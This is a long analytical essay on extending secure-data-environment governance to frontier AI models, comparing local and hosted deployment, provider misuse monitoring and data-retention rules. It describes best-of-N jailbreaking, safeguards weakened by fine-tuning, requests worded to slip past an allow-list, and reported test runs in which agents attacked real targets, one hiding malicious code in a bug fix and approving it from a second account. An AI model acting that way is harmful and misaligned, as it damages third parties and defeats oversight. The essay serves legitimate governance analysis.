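# Can the governance of secure data environments extend to frontier AI models and their monitoring?

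## Secure data environments, hosted models and the conflict between them

A secure data environment is a controlled computing environment where approved people analyse sensitive data that they cannot take away. Hospitals, statistics offices and tax authorities run these environments so that researchers can study the records of individual patients, households or firms. British institutions, which did much to develop the practice, mostly call them trusted research environments (TREs). The custodian is the body legally responsible for the data and for who may use it.

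Researchers now want to use large AI models in this work, for instance to read thousands of clinical notes that nobody has time to read. The most capable models, known as frontier models, usually run on computers owned by a cloud company or by the company that developed the model (the provider). A record sent to those computers leaves the secure data environment. Running the model inside the environment avoids this, but the provider can then no longer see attempts at misuse or correct the model when someone finds a weakness in it. The rules that protect the data long predate this choice, and how far they can apply to it is an open question.

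### From copies to supervised access

For a long time, health custodians shared data through "data release". The UK Health Data Research Alliance described the procedure in *Trusted Research Environments* (2020). The custodian approved a project, cut the dataset down to what the project needed, and sent it to the research team to analyse on the team's own machines. Custodians had to apply most of the protection before sending the data, which took time and often removed some of the detail that made the data useful. The Alliance's *Trusted Research Environments (TRE) Green Paper* (2021) pointed out that, after sending the data, the custodian had no direct control over who opened the file, what they used it for or what they published.

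Statistics offices faced this problem earlier. Stokes (2017), who was in charge of research access at the UK Office for National Statistics (ONS), recalled in *The ‘Five Safes’* a time when the office could run a survey, publish the figures and then lock away or destroy the individual answers. Researchers later wanted access to those answers, particularly from business surveys, and ONS opened its Virtual Microdata Laboratory in January 2004 to meet the demand. *Celebrating 21 years of the Secure Research Service*, by South and Corti, describes the laboratory as a set of standalone computers run by a team of four, where researchers booked a session and travelled to a secure room. The laboratory has since become the Secure Research Service, a cloud-based platform on which ONS counted 868 active projects in July 2026.

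The National Health Service (NHS) in England continued to send out copies of patient records, and relied heavily on pseudonymisation, which replaces names, addresses and NHS numbers with a code. Ben Goldacre, who led the review that the UK government published as *Better, Broader, Safer* (2022), called this a weak security practice. *Better, Broader, Safer* explains that someone who knows roughly how old a woman is, where she lives and when she had her children, such as a colleague or another parent at their school, can often pick out her record from a large file and then read everything else in it. The risk grows as the file covers more of the population and more people gain access to it.

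Objections from patients and doctors derailed two national programmes for collecting family doctors' records, care.data in 2013 and later General Practice Data for Planning and Research. By the end of 2021, about 3 million people had opted out of sharing their records beyond their own practice. Goldacre proposed bringing analysts to the data, on a small number of secure platforms that would publish logs of all activity. The UK government's *Secure data environment for NHS health and social care data* (2022) made such environments the default route to NHS data for research and analysis, with very few exceptions. The policy does not cover direct patient care, where clinicians need quicker access.

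Cost and legal liability also favoured analysing data where it was held instead of sending out copies. Under data protection law, a university can face serious financial penalties if it fails to protect personal records on its own systems, and large files are expensive to move and to store in multiple copies. According to the Alliance, by 2021 Genomics England held more than 20 petabytes of genome data, which over 2,000 researchers could analyse in place.

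Not everyone is convinced by the move to secure environments. The Alliance itself wrote in 2020 that data release was not necessarily less secure, and researchers it consulted feared that they would get less done inside someone else's system. In February 2024 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare in the United States, announced that it would move most research on its records into its own environment because of growing security risks. ResDAC's *Important Research Data Request & Access Policy Changes* (2024) sets out the plan. After 18 months of feedback, CMS postponed the requirement indefinitely and issued updated security rules instead, according to ResDAC's *News updates from CMS*. European law is stricter. Under the European Health Data Space, researchers may use pseudonymised records only if they can justify it, and then only in a secure environment without downloading or copying them, according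 to datos.gob.es, Spain's open data portal.

### The Five Safes

The proposal for a new laboratory that ONS's board considered at the beginning of 2003 included a framework for thinking about access. *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) describes how the framework developed. It initially had four headings, which were projects, people, settings and outputs. By 2008 ONS had added data, so that the framework could also describe files it published openly. A researcher in New Zealand suggested the name "Five Safes" in the early 2010s. Each heading stands for a question about a request to use data.

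- Safe people: can the custodian trust these users to handle the data properly? ONS makes every researcher pass an assessment before granting access.
- Safe projects: is this an appropriate, lawful and ethical use? The UK government's policy rules out any use of NHS data for marketing or insurance.
- Safe settings: how much protection does the place of work give? The terminals in the ONS laboratory had no email, internet connection or printer.
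- Safe data: do the data contain more detail than the project needs? Under UK LLC's *The Five Safes Framework*, the rules of a service that links long-running population studies to health records, researchers see no location in England smaller than a region.
- Safe outputs: could a published result give somebody away? A chart of company profits might contain one outlying point that anyone in the trade would recognise.

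The word "safe" has caused trouble because it suggests a standard that each part must meet separately. Green and Ritchie insist that the five parts are scales, and that custodians have to set them together. They compare ways of providing the same dataset. If a custodian puts it on a public website, nothing restrains the user, so all the protection has to come from removing detail from the data. In a secure facility, with trained users, reviewed projects, isolated machines and manual checks on results, removing names and other direct identifiers may be enough. Researchers accept the inconvenience of the facility because its data are much more detailed.

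Statistics offices in Australia, Canada, Mexico, Norway and New Zealand now describe their facilities in these terms, and the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017 builds them into law. Critics have called the framework a box-ticking exercise. All five questions concern harm done with or through the data, so it is unclear where harm done with a powerful tool would fit.

### From application to released result

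At ONS, a researcher first obtains personal accreditation. ONS asks for a degree with a substantial share of mathematics or statistics, or at least three years of quantitative research experience, but people with less can work under a supervisor who takes responsibility for them. Applicants take a free course on data security and the Five Safes, pass the assessment and sign a declaration of confidentiality. They then appear on a public register unless granted an exclusion.

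The project then needs its own approval. ONS staff check that it is feasible, specialists assess its ethics, the owners of the datasets decide whether to consent, and the UK Statistics Authority accredits it. According to ONS figures for the year to September 2026, the median application took 50 working days, including the time researchers spent answering queries, and the median wait for the data after approval was 17 working days.

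The visit may take place in a safe room at one of two ONS offices, open on weekdays from nine to four, or in a SafePod, a small secure room usually on a university campus. For some datasets, ONS lets researchers work from an approved office or their registered home address, but never from abroad. They may not use a phone except to receive a login code. ONS monitors every route of access continuously. In 2017, Stokes described cameras in the secure rooms and software that recorded every keystroke and mouse click. Secure data environments are therefore already closely monitored, but their staff look for misuse of data, while model providers look for other things.

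Anything the researcher wants to take away first goes through output checking, a review to stop personal information leaking out. An output may be a table, a passage of text or a complete paper, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance*. In the practice Stokes described, two members of staff checked each output independently, and the researcher received the file only when both were satisfied.

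Custodians also control what enters the environment. The UK government's policy for NHS data requires the owners of an environment to assess code tools and all other outside inputs before admitting them. ONS allows researchers in its Secure Research Service to use machine learning if it yields ordinary tables, charts, reports or code, but they may not import or export model files, so a team could not bring in its own language model.

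### Where a model can run, and what its provider does afterwards

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the learned numbers it uses to turn a prompt into a response. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights can run the model without the provider. Much of the disagreement about AI in secure data environments comes down to who has such a copy and whose machines the model runs on.

In a hosted deployment, the weights stay on the provider's or a cloud company's machines, and the customer sends prompts there and gets responses back. The customer needs no special hardware and always has the current version. Providers offer most of their strongest models mainly this way. If a cloud company does the hosting, its contracts with the provider and the customer determine how much the provider sees.

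In local deployment, the model instead runs on machines that the custodian controls, with no routine connection to the provider. The simplest case is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and run. The custodian copies the files in after any checks its rules require, and the model then works like any other installed software. The custodian has to supply the computing power and the staff to run it.

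A provider can also install its own closed model on a customer's site. The customer gets a licence instead of a freely usable copy, and the provider has a commercial reason to stop anyone from extracting the weights. How much the provider can see depends on the connection the parties leave open. With a permanent link for usage reports and updates, the arrangement resembles hosting. Without one, it is a local deployment, and the provider can see little more than it could with an open-weight model, though it can still enforce its contract.

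The link matters because a provider's work continues after release. Providers normally run misuse monitoring, in which software scans prompts, responses and patterns of use for signs of harm, such as an attempt to write malicious code, and staff may read the exchanges it flags. When the provider learns of a weakness, it issues a safety update, which may change the model, the access rules or the classifiers, the smaller programs that screen inputs and outputs. The provider can apply an update for every customer at once when the model runs on its own machines. It can also suspend an account. Some customers obtain zero data retention (ZDR), a promise that the provider will not store prompts and responses after processing a request, subject to stated exceptions. ZDR reduces what anyone can examine later, although the text still passes through the provider's systems.

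A provider loses most of these powers once a user downloads an open-weight model. It can publish a better version but cannot make anyone install it, and it has no account to suspend.

### A hospital team and its discharge letters

Suppose a hospital research team wants to know how often patients go home without a plan for following up an abnormal test result. The evidence is in discharge letters, which hospital doctors write at the end of a stay to tell the family doctor what happened. The hospital, as custodian, keeps 40,000 de-identified letters in its secure data environment. The team wants a frontier model to read each letter and fill in a row of a table.

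The hospital is hypothetical, but the work has precedents. The Alliance cites a system at the South London and Maudsley NHS trust that gives researchers language-processing tools on a de-identified copy of its patient records. Other custodians are more cautious about free text. UK LLC, for example, excludes any free-text field that could include personal details, because even a letter without a name may mention an unusual accident that identifies the patient.

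Under a hosted deployment, the team's program sends each letter to the model as a prompt. This conflicts with UK government policy, which requires the hospital to check all information before it leaves the environment and to release only aggregated, non-identifying results. A patient's letter is not aggregated and can identify the patient, so the hospital would need an exception or would have to extend the environment's boundary to include the machines that run the model. Extending it is conceivable because many environments already run in the cloud, where configuration and contracts set the boundary. The hospital would still need assurance that the provider's staff could not read the letters at will.

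Running an open-weight model locally keeps the letters where they are. The table shows what the hospital and the provider can each see with a local model and with a hosted one, assuming the hosted service has no special privacy terms.

| | Hospital, hosted model | Provider, hosted model | Hospital, local model | Provider, local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge letters | All | Every letter in a prompt | All | None |
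| Prompts and responses | Those it logs on its own side | All, for as long as it stores them | All, if it keeps logs | None |
| Person making the request | Named researcher and approved project | Usually just the hospital's account | Named researcher and approved project | Nothing |
| Misuse by other customers | Nothing | Patterns across accounts | Nothing | Nothing from this site |
| Safeguards in force | What the provider discloses | All | Whatever the hospital has installed | Nothing |

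Even with a hosted model, the hospital and the provider each lack information that the other has. The hospital knows that the person typing is an accredited statistician with an approved project. The provider may know only that a request came through the hospital's account, but it can recognise a prompt that resembles an attack it saw last week from another customer. Hospital staff, whose training concerns leaks of patient information, would probably miss it.

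If one member of the team asks a hosted model for help breaking into a supplier's network, the provider's classifiers may catch the request, but if the provider then suspends the hospital's account, the rest of the team loses access too. With a local model, the hospital may have the keystrokes on file without anyone checking them for such requests, and the provider never hears of it. The risk of false alarms, however, is a reason to prefer a local model. Discharge letters describe overdoses, poisonings and infections in clinical detail, so a hosted model's classifier tuned to detect talk of poisons might flag an innocent letter and send it to a reviewer at the provider whom the hospital has never vetted.

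The main proposals for dealing with this conflict differ in who is trusted with the records of use. One is to run an open-weight model inside the secure data environment and leave all oversight to the custodian. Another is to let the provider keep the records so that its staff can investigate misuse, with limits on who may read them and for how long. A third is to leave the records with the hospital, encrypted with keys that the hospital controls (customer-managed keys). The provider's software would check the records and send back only a safety signal, such as a category and a severity. A fourth is to use enclaves, which are hardware-protected areas that run code and process data out of reach of the machine's operator, together with attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that lets an outside party check which code is running.

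## The case for running the model inside the data environment

A hospital that runs the model locally does not give an AI company a copy of its discharge letters or the right to look at them. It can also inspect its own servers, whereas it would usually have to rely on the company's account of what happens on the company's servers.

The hospital can also trace every prompt it logs to a named researcher and act on what it finds. The All of Us Research Program, a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) study of volunteers' health, illustrates how a custodian can act. According to its *Policy Questions*, the programme publishes a description of every project, and anyone may ask its Resource Access Board to review one. For a serious violation, the board can recommend ending the project or disabling the researcher's account.

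Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic coding without the cloud*, note that institutions with local models pay no fee per query and no longer depend on a company's data-handling policies. In a guest post for DARE UK, a British programme for research on sensitive data, the same team argues that local models make research easier to replicate. Weights on an institution's disk stay the same until somebody replaces them, whereas a provider may retire a hosted model before anyone tries to repeat the analysis.

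All this assumes that the environment is sealed. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) warns that patient data can still leak from a locally hosted model if the software has a vulnerability, is badly configured, or contains a component that an attacker has tampered with.

### What custodians allow

PhysioNet distributes MIMIC, a widely used collection of de-identified hospital records, to researchers who sign an agreement not to share the data with third parties. Sending records to an online model counts as sharing. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) nevertheless suggested Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service to researchers who wanted to use GPT models, on condition that they opted out of human review. Researchers could opt out on the grounds, among others, that the data were sensitive and misuse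 was unlikely.

PhysioNet's current guidance, *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), strongly recommends local models and endorses no outside service. Any hosted service must offer zero data retention (ZDR), and researchers should also verify that the provider will not train on the data and that no human will review it. PhysioNet cautions that a service advertising ZDR may still fall short because of internal logging or caching, and tells researchers to avoid any service whose practices they cannot fully verify.

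Here data protection and misuse monitoring conflict directly. When a provider's classifier flags a prompt, a human reviewer can work out whether it was an attack or an innocent question about poisoning, but PhysioNet's condition rules out human review. PhysioNet's 2023 justification was that misuse is unlikely among people working with clinical data. That is plausible, but PhysioNet offered it as a reason to tick on a form and cited no evidence.

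The All of Us Research Program is stricter. Sending individual-level records to any outside system violates its code of conduct, even if the system neither stores nor uses them, so a promise of ZDR would not make the transfer permissible. Researchers may send an outside model only summary statistics they could already export, which generally means no participant counts below 20.

The NIH notice *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) applies to controlled-access genomic data, which researchers can obtain only after NIH approves their request. They may not share the data with anyone not named in the request without NIH's written permission, and NIH considers entering the data into a public AI tool a breach of that rule.

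The notice also restricts what researchers do with models on their own machines. NIH treats a generative model trained on the data, including its parameters, as a derivative of the data. Researchers may share the model only with collaborators who also have approval, and they must not keep it when the project closes. NIH called these rules interim. In its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), NIH asked for advice on preventing such leaks, and that December it proposed broader changes to its policy on controlled-access data. Harvard Medical School, which tracks regulatory changes for its researchers, still listed the proposal as pending in November 2026.

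The ban in UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* is narrower and applies to putting participant-level data into publicly available generative models. UK Biobank also has looser rules on trained models, which researchers may share if they have established that the models cannot reproduce participants' data or substitute for access to that data.

Some custodians who refuse hosted models also restrict local ones. In December 2025, UK LLC (2025) let researchers apply to bring a pre-trained model into its environment if they named the model and explained its use. By May 2026, UK LLC (2026) had reversed this and barred researchers from bringing in any pre-trained model or weights "under any circumstances". It cited public concern about security, disclosure and biased results, and said it would probably broaden the rules as it better understood the risks. Under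 rules like these and those of ONS, a team can use a local language model only if the environment's operator supplies one.

### Where local models already run

Few secure data environments appear to run AI models inside the environment. The 2026 DARE UK post still urges their operators to offer local models. The All of Us Research Program lets researchers install AI software on a virtual machine inside its environment if the software never contacts an outside service. Researchers must check this themselves, and the programme suggests reading the tool's documentation. The more widely available of the programme's two data tiers has little text for a language model to read, because clinical notes and free-text survey answers have been removed. A model could still help to write analysis code.

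Hospitals and universities have gone further, but their services are for their own staff and students and lack the project approvals and output checking of a secure data environment. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* describes a pilot on a hospital's own machines. The hospital had to settle data protection, information security, compliance and user training before the rollout. The University of Oulu in Finland has a preview service that lets staff put confidential and personal data into its local models. In Norway, NTNU runs Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese open-weight model, on its own computing cluster.

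NTNU states that it does not store requests that programs send to its models. RWTH Aachen University makes a similar promise in *LLM Hosting* for a beta service it offers for sensitive data. Users worried about privacy will welcome that, but a custodian who copied these settings would lack the session records that make local oversight possible, and neither the custodian nor the provider could reconstruct what a user had done.

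A hospital without suitable hardware might rent it. *Beyond Pre-Training* (2026) describes a design from the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS, in which the centre supplies isolated machines and encrypted storage, and the institution that owns the data holds the only keys. The institution can run its own model on these machines, and CSCS sees none of the work. This protects the patients, but it also means the institution has to do all the monitoring itself.

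### What it costs in capability

The best open-weight models are now close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months on benchmark scores. He put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind, which matters to any custodian unwilling to run a Chinese model. The research group Epoch AI found a similar gap in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

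A hospital gets these results only if it can run the largest models. As the DARE UK post points out, the most powerful open-weight models need expensive computers that most researchers do not have. Nixon and colleagues therefore tested eight smaller models, which can run on a laptop or on a computer with a good graphics card. They used records from Next Steps, a study that has followed young people in England from age 14 to 32, and set 20 tasks that experienced researchers had already completed by hand. In each task, the model had to write and run code that turned raw survey answers into variables ready for analysis, such as ethnicity or household income. The team then compared the model's dataset with the researchers' version cell by cell.

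The best model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, fully completed 75% of the tasks and got 86% of the 102 variables right. Most models handled sex and body mass index well, since these are defined in much the same way everywhere. None ever fully completed housing tenure, which depends on categories specific to the survey. The models had detailed instructions for every variable in these tests. With briefer instructions, closer to what a busy researcher might type, no model got more than about 63% of its variables right.

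Some of the errors would be hard to spot. Ministral 3 14B, the weakest model that produced usable data, wrote code that ran without warnings and produced variables that looked normal. But it coded some missing incomes as a real income band. In the correct data, people in paid work at 19 had incomes at 32 that were on average £38.64 lower than those of the others, while in Ministral's data they were £10.60 higher. Gemma's data gave the right answer in all six regressions the team checked.

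Nixon and colleagues tested no closed model, so their results cannot show how much better a hosted one would have done. They also did not test whether models can read clinical text, which is what the hospital team needs. When researchers only need help writing code, they can sometimes avoid the choice by describing the variables to a hosted model or giving it synthetic data, without showing it a real record. The hospital team cannot do this, because the letters are the data the model has to read.

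### Replacing the provider's safeguards

A hospital that runs its own model also takes over much of the provider's safety work. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) points out that open-weight models may lack the controls that surround a hosted service. Developers train many models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can weaken these safeguards with further training. Compressing a model to fit a smaller machine can also weaken them unintentionally.

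A custodian can add its own classifiers. Several are free to download, including Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. In October 2025, OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss-safeguard, which take the deployer's written policy and a piece of text, and reason about whether the text breaks the policy. This could suit a hospital, whose policy could allow an account of an overdose in a discharge letter but prohibit a request for help in poisoning someone. OpenAI acknowledged that the models are slow and costly to run, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples may perform better.

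Zhou and colleagues offer some evidence on how well such tools work together. Their system, built from existing tools for small language models, makes four decisions about each request: whether to admit it, which set of rules applies, whether there is enough evidence to support an answer, and whether to release the answer. When the researchers stopped the first check from blocking requests, the system released substantially more answers that it should have held back. In another test, they left every check running but withheld the retrieved evidence from the final one, and the accuracy of its decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. A custodian who installs several good classifiers without connecting them may therefore get much less protection than expected.

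The second result mainly measures whether answers were faithful to their sources, not whether the system could catch a malicious user. The system also handled each request separately, so it would miss a user who spread a harmful task over several innocent-looking prompts. Its first check admits any request that matches a list of harmless patterns, without running the classifier. A hospital would want such a list to avoid constant false alarms about clinical text, but a determined user could word harmful requests to match it.

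The system records every decision, including decisions to let a request through, along with the rule and evidence behind it. A secure data environment could add these records to its existing logs, but somebody would still have to read them. UK LLC's 2025 policy provided for regular audits of projects and outputs, to make sure that researchers used a model only for the questions in their approved application. The auditors would probably notice a model predicting a disease outside the project, but they would be less likely to recognise a request for malicious code.

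### If anyone can download the model

Defenders of local deployment can reply that this matters little, because monitoring one research site would prevent almost no harm. A person who wants help with a cyberattack can download the same open-weight model at home, where nobody has checked their identity or is recording their keystrokes, so they would have little reason to use a secure data environment.

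The argument is largely right about general misuse of a model that is already public. It is weaker where the hospital supplies something the user could not easily get elsewhere, such as computing power. Few people can run the largest open-weight models at home, so a site that offers one to its researchers gives them a more capable tool than they would otherwise have.

The data also creates a risk. Anyone can download the model, but only approved researchers can use it on the 40,000 discharge letters. A researcher could ask the model to find a neighbour or a celebrity from a few known facts, and the model could search all the letters far faster than a person could read them. This risk alone makes monitoring at the site worthwhile, and the custodian is better placed to do it than the model's provider because the custodian knows what the project is for.

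The argument also fails for models that are not public. Providers can install closed models on isolated sites, where users may have access to capabilities that no downloadable model has.

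## The case for letting the provider keep records of use

Providers of closed models more capable than any that people can download argue that they need to see how customers use these models, and to keep a record for some time afterwards. A classifier that checks each request separately, as Zhou and colleagues' system did, can miss a harmful task that a user has split across several requests.

### Misuse spread over many requests

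Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A user asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Security staff ask both questions in their work, but the two together may suggest that someone is planning a break-in.

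Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also worries about people who try to get past the safeguards through repeated attempts. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one will work. A system that discards the attempts cannot count them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives state espionage and data extortion as further examples of misuse that becomes apparent only across many requests. Attackers may also use several customers' accounts, which no single customer could spot from its own records.

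The hospital has its own reason to want this monitoring, because its login details could be stolen. Anthropic reports in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials taken from business customers. A thief's requests look to the provider like any others from the hospital's account, and a sudden change in the account's pattern of use may be the only clue. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, also notes that an attacker may turn a compromised account against the customer's own systems and staff. Anthropic says it caught several such attacks only by looking across many requests.

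AI agents, which work through long tasks using software tools, can also do harm that nobody requested. In tests described in the same post, the UK's AI Security Institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models, with some safeguards removed and internet access allowed. In ten runs the models acted against real targets. In the most serious, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, and used a second account to approve the change. Several of its steps, such as registering an account, would look ordinary on their own.

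Records also help after a safeguard fails. For eleven months, Anthropic left the classifiers that block help with biological weapons switched off for the roughly 50,000 contractors who rate its models' answers. The setting that turned them off also stopped the system from logging what they would have flagged. Because Anthropic had kept transcripts, it could later search them with another model, and it found no evidence of concerning misuse. In another incident, one of its agents, which an employee was using, deleted many jobs on a computing cluster. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but cannot confirm it, because nobody had logged the employee's use.

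The reasoning is sound, but Anthropic has not said how many attacks it would have missed without the extra records. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of that period came before Anthropic introduced its retention rule in June, and it already stored text from customers who had no ZDR arrangement. Those cases therefore cannot show how much it gained by ending ZDR for its other customers.

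### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Its *System Card* (2026) explains that they have the same weights. Fable is for general use and has classifiers that block high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic offers Mythos only to vetted partners, with some of these safeguards lifted. Anthropic designated both as "Covered Models", its term for models that are substantially more capable than earlier ones and create elevated risk if misused.

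Under the rule in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and responses for at least 30 days, then deletes them automatically unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. The rule applied on every platform that offered the models, including the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The research firm Forrester told its clients in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) that the rule overrode zero data retention (ZDR) agreements they had already negotiated, with no opt-out. They could keep ZDR only by staying with other Claude models.

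Software does the first review of the stored text. The *AI Advisory* from the security company JetStream summarised the terms as allowing a limited group of approved reviewers to read text flagged for serious harm. By July, Anthropic was using broader wording. People could review text only through a controlled access path, "for example" when software flagged it for potential harm. If JetStream's summary was accurate, Anthropic had given itself more discretion. It also promised that by default no employee could read stored conversations, and that a tamper-proof log would record all access.

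The cloud companies enforced the rule through account settings. On Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to models, customers had to turn on a mode that allows AWS to share data with a model's provider. According to AWS's *Data retention*, until they did so, AWS listed Fable 5 as unavailable and blocked requests to it. Customers could turn the mode on for a single project. An organisation could also lock the setting to stop individual teams from accepting retention on their own, which would suit a custodian. On Microsoft's Foundry service, customers with ZDR had to create a separate subscription.

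The two companies described the arrangement differently. AWS told customers that it shared prompts and responses with Anthropic and that they were kept for up to 30 days. Anthropic told Bedrock customers that the stored data stayed in AWS. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's systems read the text on AWS machines, but a custodian who must record where patient data goes would need a clearer answer in the contract.

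### How customers reacted

The best-known reaction came from Microsoft. The day after the release, Warren (2026) cited unnamed sources in The Verge article *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns*, which reported that the company was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5. According to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*, Reuters carried the story the same day but cited The Verge, so the Reuters report was not independent confirmation.

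The restriction was also narrower than some headlines suggested. The Free Press Journal reported that it applied to the menu for choosing a model in Microsoft's internal versions of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Staff could still use other Claude models, which ran under ZDR. Microsoft's lawyers were reviewing the terms, and it was uncertain whether they would approve Fable. Meanwhile, Microsoft was offering Fable to its cloud customers.

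Some organisations objected for reasons unrelated to personal data. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because this would have exposed its private questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

Regulated businesses also had legal difficulties. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data violated privacy frameworks and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That claim is too broad, because the GDPR does not in itself prohibit storing data for 30 days. It does require a lawful basis and a defined purpose, with stricter conditions for health data, and a custodian may struggle to justify storing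 patient letters so that an AI company can look for cyberattacks.

In the United States, a hospital generally needs a business associate agreement before an outside company handles patient records on its behalf. The consultancy IntuitionLabs quotes Anthropic as saying that no configuration of Claude Code or Cowork, its tools for coding and office work, brought Covered Models under such an agreement. On its original terms, Fable 5 also did not meet PhysioNet's conditions for using hosted services with the MIMIC hospital records.

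Anthropic defended the rule in a risk report on August 14 as essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. It expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not follow. Its willingness to lose sales is some evidence that it believes the rule is needed.

OpenAI took a different approach and on August 19 previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect misuse across requests without showing OpenAI the text. About two weeks later, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let customers keep the records in their own cloud storage. Until that was ready, Anthropic would let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention (ZDR).

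Anthropic still required retention by default, despite Willing's headline that it had dropped the requirement. In late November, its *Covered Models* page still listed 30 days' retention for every Covered Model, including the new Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The temporary ZDR offer applied to the Fable models, mainly for customers' own internal business applications, and Anthropic could withdraw it. Anthropic's classifiers still checked requests as they arrived.

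Anthropic's offer to go without stored text from selected companies for a few months weakens the claim that retention is essential for every customer. Anthropic could reasonably regard well-known companies as less likely to attack anyone, but thieves can steal their credentials too.

### OpenAI's monitoring tiers

OpenAI has a similar default to Anthropic's rule for its API, the interface through which a customer's software sends prompts. It keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, responses and its classifiers' results, for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

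Customers can apply for one of two exemptions. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps their content out of these logs. ZDR does the same and, in the main text services, also overrides any request to save a response for later use. OpenAI makes customers with either exemption responsible for making sure their users follow its policies. A hospital with an exemption would therefore take on some of the supervision, much as it would with a local model.

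After giving written notice, OpenAI can also make a customer ineligible for these exemptions on a particular model. It may then apply Private Retention, which stores content encrypted and excludes human review unless the law requires it. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead apply Safety Retention, which allows it to store content that its classifiers flag and let staff read that content.

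| Arrangement | Who it applies to | Text kept for misuse monitoring | Human review by the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | API customers without an exemption | Up to 30 days, sometimes longer | Not ruled out |
| OpenAI, Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR | Approved customers | None | No stored text to review |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | Customers OpenAI notifies | Encrypted records on infrastructure OpenAI manages | Only if the law requires it |
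| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Customers OpenAI notifies | Content its classifiers flag | Yes |
| Anthropic, Covered Models | All customers by default | At least 30 days | Through a controlled path, for example after a flag |
| Anthropic, temporary ZDR on Fable | Eligible customers | None | No stored text to review |

If OpenAI's software detects possible child sexual abuse material in an image or file, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, even if the customer has an exemption such as zero data retention (ZDR).

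Anthropic's rule depends on which model a hospital uses, so the hospital can find out before a project starts whether the provider will store its letters. OpenAI's rules let more customers avoid storage, but a hospital with zero data retention (ZDR) might learn halfway through a project that its model no longer qualifies for it.

ZDR also does not cover every part of OpenAI's service. A team with 40,000 letters might choose the batch service, which processes large sets of requests together, but it is not eligible for ZDR, so the team would have to use a service that is. OpenAI also offers storage but not processing in the United Kingdom, so a British hospital's letters might go abroad even if nobody stored them there.

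### Why fewer refusals come with more monitoring

Providers are most reluctant to give up records of use for the models that refuse the fewest requests. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved users models with reduced refusals for defensive security work. It has two levels of access: Daybreak Blue, for tasks such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins, and Daybreak Red, for advanced security testing, which is normally available only to organisations. Approval at either level does not include ZDR. The specialised model GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval, and an API project that combines it with ZDR must have Private Safety Processing in place.

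A refusal stops a harmful request before any damage occurs. When a provider lifts refusals for a company that tests its own network, it also lifts them for anyone who gets into that company's account. An authorised tester and a criminal may type the same prompt, and the provider cannot tell from the text which of them has permission to test the system. It has to judge by who is asking and what they do over time.

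Vetting helps with the first of these, but the provider still may not know who is using the account. Willing (2026), in *Fable 5’s Double Exposure*, criticised the near-total lack of identity infrastructure around frontier models. An account with fewer restrictions is also more attractive to a thief. Users of secure data environments accept a similar bargain, with closer supervision in return for more detailed data.

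The hospital team does not need a model that refuses less to read discharge letters. Under Anthropic's default, it would still have to let the company store records of its use, because other people could misuse the same model. Anthropic can point out that Fable has the same weights as Mythos, so a user who gets past Fable's classifiers might reach the capabilities they are meant to block. The company's tests suggested that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible.

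### A second store of sensitive text

Under these terms, a copy of the hospital's letters would be stored for a month outside its secure data environment. Confidentiality rules often limit who may see a record, so even a well-protected copy can break them. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its customers work under such rules, for example with privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and want their own trained staff to do any human review. Companies also told Anthropic that if another business stores their data, they have to notify their own customers and update contracts.

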